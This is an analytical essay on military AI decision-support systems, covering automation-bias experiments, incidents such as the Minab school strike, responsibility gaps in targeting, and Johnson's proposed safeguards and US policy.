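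The gap in automation bias is better evidence, though its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education and training explain it but say they cannot prove it. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, a sensible cue that made almost no difference to the public. Knowledge of AI may not be what protected the cadets, since neither a person's background in AI nor their practice score significantly predicted in the statistical model whether they would follow wrong advice.

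Neither group followed the AI significantly more than the human analyst. This result counts against Johnson's point about anthropomorphism. If people follow advice from a person no more than advice from a machine, making the machine seem human should not make them follow it much more, at least in a task like this one.

Results from cadets may not apply to commanders, and chatbots became part of ordinary life in the three years between the two surveys. The experiment also left out errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. A bigger difficulty for Johnson's argument is that everyone in the experiment answered before hearing the advice and could check it by eye, while a commander may see the machine's list first and have nothing to check it against.

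### Other tests of deference

The 702 members of the public came from an earlier study of 9,000 adults, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). It found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, while people who knew a little relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The finding is now partly out of date, because someone who knew a little about AI in 2022 had probably never used a chatbot.

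In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues reported that people trusted AI recommendations too much even when deciding whether to kill. Their participants were also members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn, however, cite research suggesting that people take more care when lives are at stake.

Senior officers report trusting AI more for some uses than for others. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated nine hypothetical uses of AI that differed in features such as purpose, precision and human oversight. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for moderately precise systems and 0.70 for the most precise. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and less when it was fully autonomous.

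Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that soldiers defer uncritically to machines. But it is evidence of what officers say they want, and a commander who trusts only accurate systems still has to know whether the one she is using is accurate today. The article is also about trust in AI for strategic decisions, whereas the scenarios described new Army technology in a large war and did not require any officer to accept or refuse strategic advice.

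Trainee officers in Australia seem to have largely ignored AI-style image labels when deciding whether to shoot. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports two rounds of tests in 2024, with 54 trainees and then another 27. The trainees watched short films in which a stranger appears near friendly personnel, and had to shoot or hold fire. Some films carried labels like those that image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether trainees decided correctly, even after the researchers blurred and darkened the films for the second round.

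The trainees could have used help. In one version of the clear films, the estimated chance of a correct decision fell from 94% to 32% when the stranger held an oddly shaped camera instead of a rifle. But many trainees reported that they stopped trusting the labels once they noticed a mistake. The researchers also warn that the films were short and simple, with little sense of urgency.

Half the labels in the Australian experiment were wrong, as was about half the advice in the West Point one. An army would be unlikely to field a system that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make significantly more errors of this kind when automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. Neither experiment can therefore rule out that people would defer heavily to a good system. Improving the software may even make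 officers worse at catching the mistakes that remain.

### The Vincennes, the Patriots and the Minab school

In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. Deferring to the system would have saved the passengers. The case also counts against the simple rule Johnson draws from earlier research, that stress makes people rely more on machines.

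Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot air-defence missile's automated tracking and identification failed and three people died. Deference contributed to the deaths, as established practice was to default to the automated settings. Researchers would not find this cause in an experiment on individual bias, because soldiers who follow established practice are doing what their organisation expects. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge the danger that personnel could be told, through standing procedures, to trust AI more than its accuracy warrants.

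Commanders may also make the important decision long before anyone looks at a target. Israel used a system called Lavender to search for suspected combatants in Gaza, and early reports suggested that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted. If so, the commanders kept control, but they exercised it when they set those levels.

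The US military's Maven Smart System combines image recognition with other data to identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people using Maven in the 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than two thousand. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days.

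Speed of this kind doesn't necessarily make targeting more careful. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm increased after AI was introduced, though that alone doesn't show that AI caused the increase.

On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and said there were grounds to believe that the US airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). More than 120 of the dead were reportedly children. The US military has not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026).

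Accounts of what caused the strike on an Iranian school depend heavily on a Bloomberg investigation. It cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Erfan (2026), writing in a partisan newsletter, relays these findings under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The headline overstates the findings, because the officials named AI as one cause among several and the Pentagon has not published a conclusion.

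Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said on 23 October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. According to Newsweek, the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Petraeus and Bloomberg could both be right. If Maven recommended the school and an officer approved the strike, a human was in the loop, but the approval did not protect the children. Minab would then be the clearest real example so far of the problem Johnson describes. But old images could also have misled a human analyst, and the crucial question would be whether anyone still had time to notice that they were old. People may also have failed to raise the alarm because the system hadn't, which would be an error of omission, the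 kind the West Point experiment could not measure.

The Yeshiva World reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. A second system could catch such a mistake if it uses newer information. But it will probably repeat the error if it relies on the same outdated records, and an officer who gets the same result from both systems will have even less reason to check it herself.

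## Who is responsible, and which safeguards would help

Johnson begins his summary for the European Leadership Network by predicting that when the fighting in Ukraine ends, people will ask who was responsible for its lethal decisions. He expects such questions to get harder as AI takes a larger part in war. One proposed solution is to build ethics into the machines, so that a weapon or planning tool would refuse to do what a decent soldier would refuse, but Johnson doubts that this would solve much.

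### Coding ethics into machines

Johnson argues that trying to give AI a conscience shifts moral responsibility onto technology and only smooths over the conflicts that make these decisions hard. Suppose an army programs its planning software never to recommend a strike that would probably kill more than five civilians. An officer who approves a strike that will probably kill four can say it was within the limit, and the programmer who entered the limit can say an officer approved the strike. Deciding whether the target was worth four deaths is as hard as before, but neither of them has to feel responsible for that decision.

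The same example also weakens Johnson's argument. An officer who relies on instinct may never admit, even to herself, how many deaths she would accept. In the example, somebody chose the number five and wrote it down. Coding ethics could therefore make a moral choice easier to trace, if the army names the person who made it.

A limit like this still leaves out a lot. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), argues that no code can fully capture proportionality, the rule that harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can estimate the physical damage to a religious site, he writes, but not the cultural or spiritual injury. That is too strong, since a current language model could probably describe the injury quite well, but somebody still has to decide how much it should count.

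Johnson also asks whose moral code the machines would follow, a question that remains even if they behave better than soldiers. Giordano and Annett (2026), in *Controlling Command*, propose a framework that sets shared norms while recognising that values differ around the world. That should work for rules that most armed forces already accept, such as the ban on deliberately attacking civilians. It is less useful for deciding how much extra danger soldiers should face to spare civilians, because allies in the same war may disagree. They would have to agree on one answer or let each country's software apply its own.

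### When nobody deserves the blame

In a hypothetical case, a planning system recommends shelling a warehouse beside a river crossing. It has combined thousands of intercepted messages and drone images, and the commander has ten minutes to decide. The plan looks odd to her, but the system has a good record and she has been ordered to use it. She approves the plan, and the shells kill forty people who had taken shelter in the warehouse that morning.

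The engineers could not have foreseen this, and the officials who tested the system had found it more accurate than human staff. The commander followed her instructions, and it makes no sense to blame the software. This is a responsibility gap, a case in which people have died and nobody can fairly be blamed.

Philosophers first raised the problem for weapons that act with no human in the loop. Simpson argues that it also arises with a human in the loop. His first example is an imagined successor to the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles. The new gun must hit 1,000 targets in five seconds while an operator holds down a button to keep approving. She is in the loop by definition, but five milliseconds per target is too little time for her to judge any of them. A navy might like this arrangement because it could hold her liable and escape blame itself, which Simpson calls exploitative.

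The warehouse commander has more time, but she can judge a plan of "unpredictable brilliance" only by the system's general record. The people who bought and approved the system were responsible for establishing that record, so Simpson absolves her as long as she used the system as directed. He applies the same reasoning to plans that don't look odd, and accepts that she would also lose the credit for her victories.

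Simpson thinks responsibility passes mostly to the people and institutions that authorise and regulate the system, rather than disappearing, but being responsible for something is different from deserving blame for it. Armed forces are already allowed to attack a valuable target knowing that some civilians will probably die, and he applies the same reasoning to the risk that a machine will make a mistake. He requires the system to endanger civilians less than a force without it would, and as little as the technology allows. If the officials met that condition, the deaths in the warehouse would be a tragedy for which nobody is to blame.

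Simpson probably lets the commander off too easily. She may know something the testers didn't, for example that refugees had been moving along the river all week, and a call to the nearest patrol might take two minutes. Even if she can't check whether the plan is clever, she may be able to check whether the warehouse is empty. His argument absolves her only to the extent that she couldn't reasonably have found out more.

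### Command responsibility

Under the military doctrine of command responsibility, a court can convict a commander of crimes her forces committed only if she had effective control over them, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This looks like a good model for AI, since commanders are already held responsible for soldiers whose minds they cannot inspect.

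But the doctrine requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and software can't commit one. A court could apply the doctrine only by analogy, or else try the commander for her own decision to attack. In the warehouse case, she had some control because she could have stopped the plan. Whether she should have known about the families depends on what warning she had. If she had none, a court would rightly not convict her under the doctrine, but the responsibility gap would remain.

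Military discipline is stricter than criminal law. Filler points out that US Navy Regulations make a captain responsible for her ship even if she was asleep when it collided with another ship. The navy relieves her of command because she should have built a crew that acts responsibly without her. An army could likewise remove the warehouse commander without proving that she committed a crime.

This rule settles formal liability, and any armed force could adopt it immediately. But Johnson worries that nobody really makes the moral decision, and dismissing an officer afterwards doesn't show that anyone did. The rule may help beforehand, since an officer who expects to lose her command will probably check more carefully. If she has no means of checking, though, the rule only determines who is punished.

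### Control before deployment and better records

A better reply to Johnson is that a commander can exercise control before a weapon fires. Filler argues that she exercises judgement when she decides which kinds of target a system may attack and under what conditions. If the system stays within those limits, she is still responsible for the attacks she has delegated to it, even if nobody supervises it once it is running. Most artillery shells can't be recalled after firing either, and people usually still hold someone responsible for where they land.

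Filler argues that before a commander uses the system, she must understand the limits of its training data, its blind spots and the ways it fails, and that if she can't explain when it is reliable, she has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. Developers are responsible for foreseeable flaws, operators for how they use the system in context, and states for the laws and institutions that govern it.

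This addresses Johnson's worry, at least for weapons, because somebody makes the moral decision while there is still time to think. In his Taiwan scenario, an officer in Beijing would have had to decide beforehand whether drones that lost contact could attack an American carrier. This works less well for software that gives advice. A commander can limit what planning software may propose, but she can't judge its plans in advance, because much of their value is that nobody has thought of them yet. Responsibility may therefore be clearer for a weapon with a narrow task and no human in the loop than for a planning tool whose recommendations a commander must approve one by one.

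Filler goes too far when he says that any gap in accountability results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. Everyone in the warehouse case may have done their job competently. Filler's reply shows who must answer for the deaths, but Simpson could accept all of it and still deny that any of those people deserve blame.

Filler also thinks that AI can make accountability clearer. People under stress have always made decisions that are hard to reconstruct, but software can record what information it considered and which options it rejected. Such a log could show investigators that the system had a report of refugees and never displayed it. That would help with Johnson's concern that software controls what a commander sees, though only after the event. Filler stresses that being able to trace a decision is different from having a person answer for it. A log by itself helps establish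 formal liability, but it addresses Johnson's concern only if commanders use it to change how they decide.

His other argument is aimed at commanders who would refuse to use AI to avoid the problem. If a tightly constrained system would kill fewer civilians than a slower human process, a commander who chooses the human process accepts avoidable deaths to keep her conscience clean. This is a serious objection to abolishing military AI, but Johnson doesn't propose abolition.

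Filler also believes that nobody may ethically use a system they can't reliably understand. The warehouse commander's system is more accurate than her staff, but she can't inspect it, so one of Filler's principles requires her to use it and another forbids it. Filler accepts that every choice in war leaves some moral burden, which may well be true but doesn't settle what she should do.

### Johnson's four remedies

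Johnson concedes that nobody can avoid the AI commander problem completely, but in the 2023 summary he proposes four ways to reduce it. The first is to design reliable and secure systems, with extensive testing and protection against cyber-attack. This is sensible but hard to reconcile with his premise that machines cannot reliably support human command. If the premise is right, testing could make a drone's navigation dependable but not an AI's advice about starting a war. A reliable system can also do harm while working as specified. In Filler's example, software trained in cities flags certain behaviour as hostile, though it is normal for civilians in the countryside.

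The second remedy is to limit the authority of AI systems and have human operators approve their decisions. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, for example, is easy to state, but it would not have prevented the nuclear detonation in the Taiwan scenario, because people ordered it.

The third safeguard, clear protocols for how and when systems may decide, fits the scenario best. A rule that drones may not start a new attack after losing contact would have spared the carrier, if the drones had followed it. But the rule would also have let the United States disable the swarm by jamming its communications, so China would have a strong reason not to adopt it. Johnson recommends confidence-building measures, and two rivals might accept such a rule if each trusted the other to keep it. But neither can easily inspect the other's software.

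Johnson's last remedy is continued research on safety and ethics, including fail-safes. This is largely uncontroversial, but too general to assess as a whole. A fail-safe needs a safe state to return to. For the drone swarm, that would be holding fire, but if a ship's missile defences stopped firing during an attack, the crew could be killed.

### Whether approval works if approvers defer

The second remedy depends on people sometimes rejecting a system's proposals. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, 10 of them wrong, and an officer rejects half of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. He rejects 5 wrong targets and about 50 correct ones, so roughly nine in ten of his rejections are mistakes.

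His superiors will probably notice the lost targets and press him to approve more. But he has also prevented five strikes on the wrong people, and losing a real target for a day will often do less harm than that. Human approval can therefore be worth having even if the person is usually wrong to object. If he defers completely, his approval prevents no wrong strikes. The experiments on deference don't settle how close officers would come to deferring completely to a very accurate system.

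Approvers' judgement may also get worse with practice. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, draw on Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom by exercising it. They argue that commanders who repeatedly defer to AI will lose some of their judgement, even if the AI improves their decisions in the meantime. They also think it would be imprudent for officers to ignore useful tools. The argument is plausible but philosophical. They discuss Israel's use of AI in Gaza without judging whether it had this effect on the leaders involved.

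Approval is most likely to work when the officer has time, some information that doesn't come from the machine, and superiors who won't punish him for refusing. A headquarters could provide all of these for a few important decisions a day, but hardly for a thousand targets. Filler therefore trusts testing, legal review and limits on use more than a last-second override.

### Johnson's 2026 framework

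Johnson pays more attention to the approver in his 2026 *International Affairs* article, *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* He proposes a framework for decision-support systems that combines virtue ethics (acting as a person of good character would), deontology (following duties whatever the results) and consequentialism (judging actions by their outcomes).

A system could combine duty-based, consequentialist and virtue ethics by ruling out plans that breach a duty and comparing the likely results of the rest, while the commander brings the character needed to choose well. Johnson also adapts exemplarism, the idea that people learn what is right from those they admire. Stanislav Petrov, who disbelieved a Soviet system's warning of incoming missiles, would be an obvious model for officers who have to doubt a machine.

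The framework would build ethical considerations into the design of AI, which is close to what Johnson criticised in 2023. He can answer that it is meant to support human decisions, not replace them. A commander still has to decide for herself if the software displays a question, such as whether anyone has checked the warehouse for refugees, but she may stop thinking if it labels the strike ethical. Whoever chooses the questions still influences her decision, though, so Johnson has to say whose moral code they reflect.

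Johnson's practical safeguards are mandatory override mechanisms, systems to calibrate trust, and context-specific training. An override guarantees that a commander can refuse, but the harder problem is that she may not want to. Trust calibration addresses that problem more directly because it aims to match her trust to the system's reliability in the case before her. For example, a warning that the satellite images are several years old would do this, and might help prevent a mistake like the one reported at Minab.

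The same warning may not work on everyone. Johnson (2026), in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, argues that flexible leaders who think in probabilities will treat machine advice differently from leaders bound to a doctrine. Training delivered by AI could also have unwanted effects. *Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* warns of "simulated virtue", in which trainees learn to give answers that sound ethical without acquiring the judgement behind them.

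The abstract of a June 2026 conference paper with nearly the same title, evidently also by Johnson, adds audit trails, a log of dissent and a count of how often people override the machine. The log could protect the officer who rejected 55 targets by recording his reasons. The count is harder to interpret because a low number could mean the software is excellent or nobody is checking it. An army could find out which by planting errors in exercises and seeing how many its officers catch.

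### What US policy requires

US policy on autonomous weapons is based on Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but not a human in the loop for every attack. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the quoted phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition excludes software that only recommends a plan to a commander, even though that is the kind of AI that worries Johnson most.

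In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the standard into law and specify what it requires. Systems would have to let people supervise and stop them, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would forbid AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would not forbid it to help choose nuclear targets. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work against enemies who adapt, though the department has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

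These rules were still a proposal in the autumn, when the Center for American Progress, a think tank, published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is moving quickly to expand its use of autonomous systems. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a new command for unmanned forces to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The deadlines she describes cover the choice of a commander, careers in robotics and new legal powers, but none concerns human judgement.
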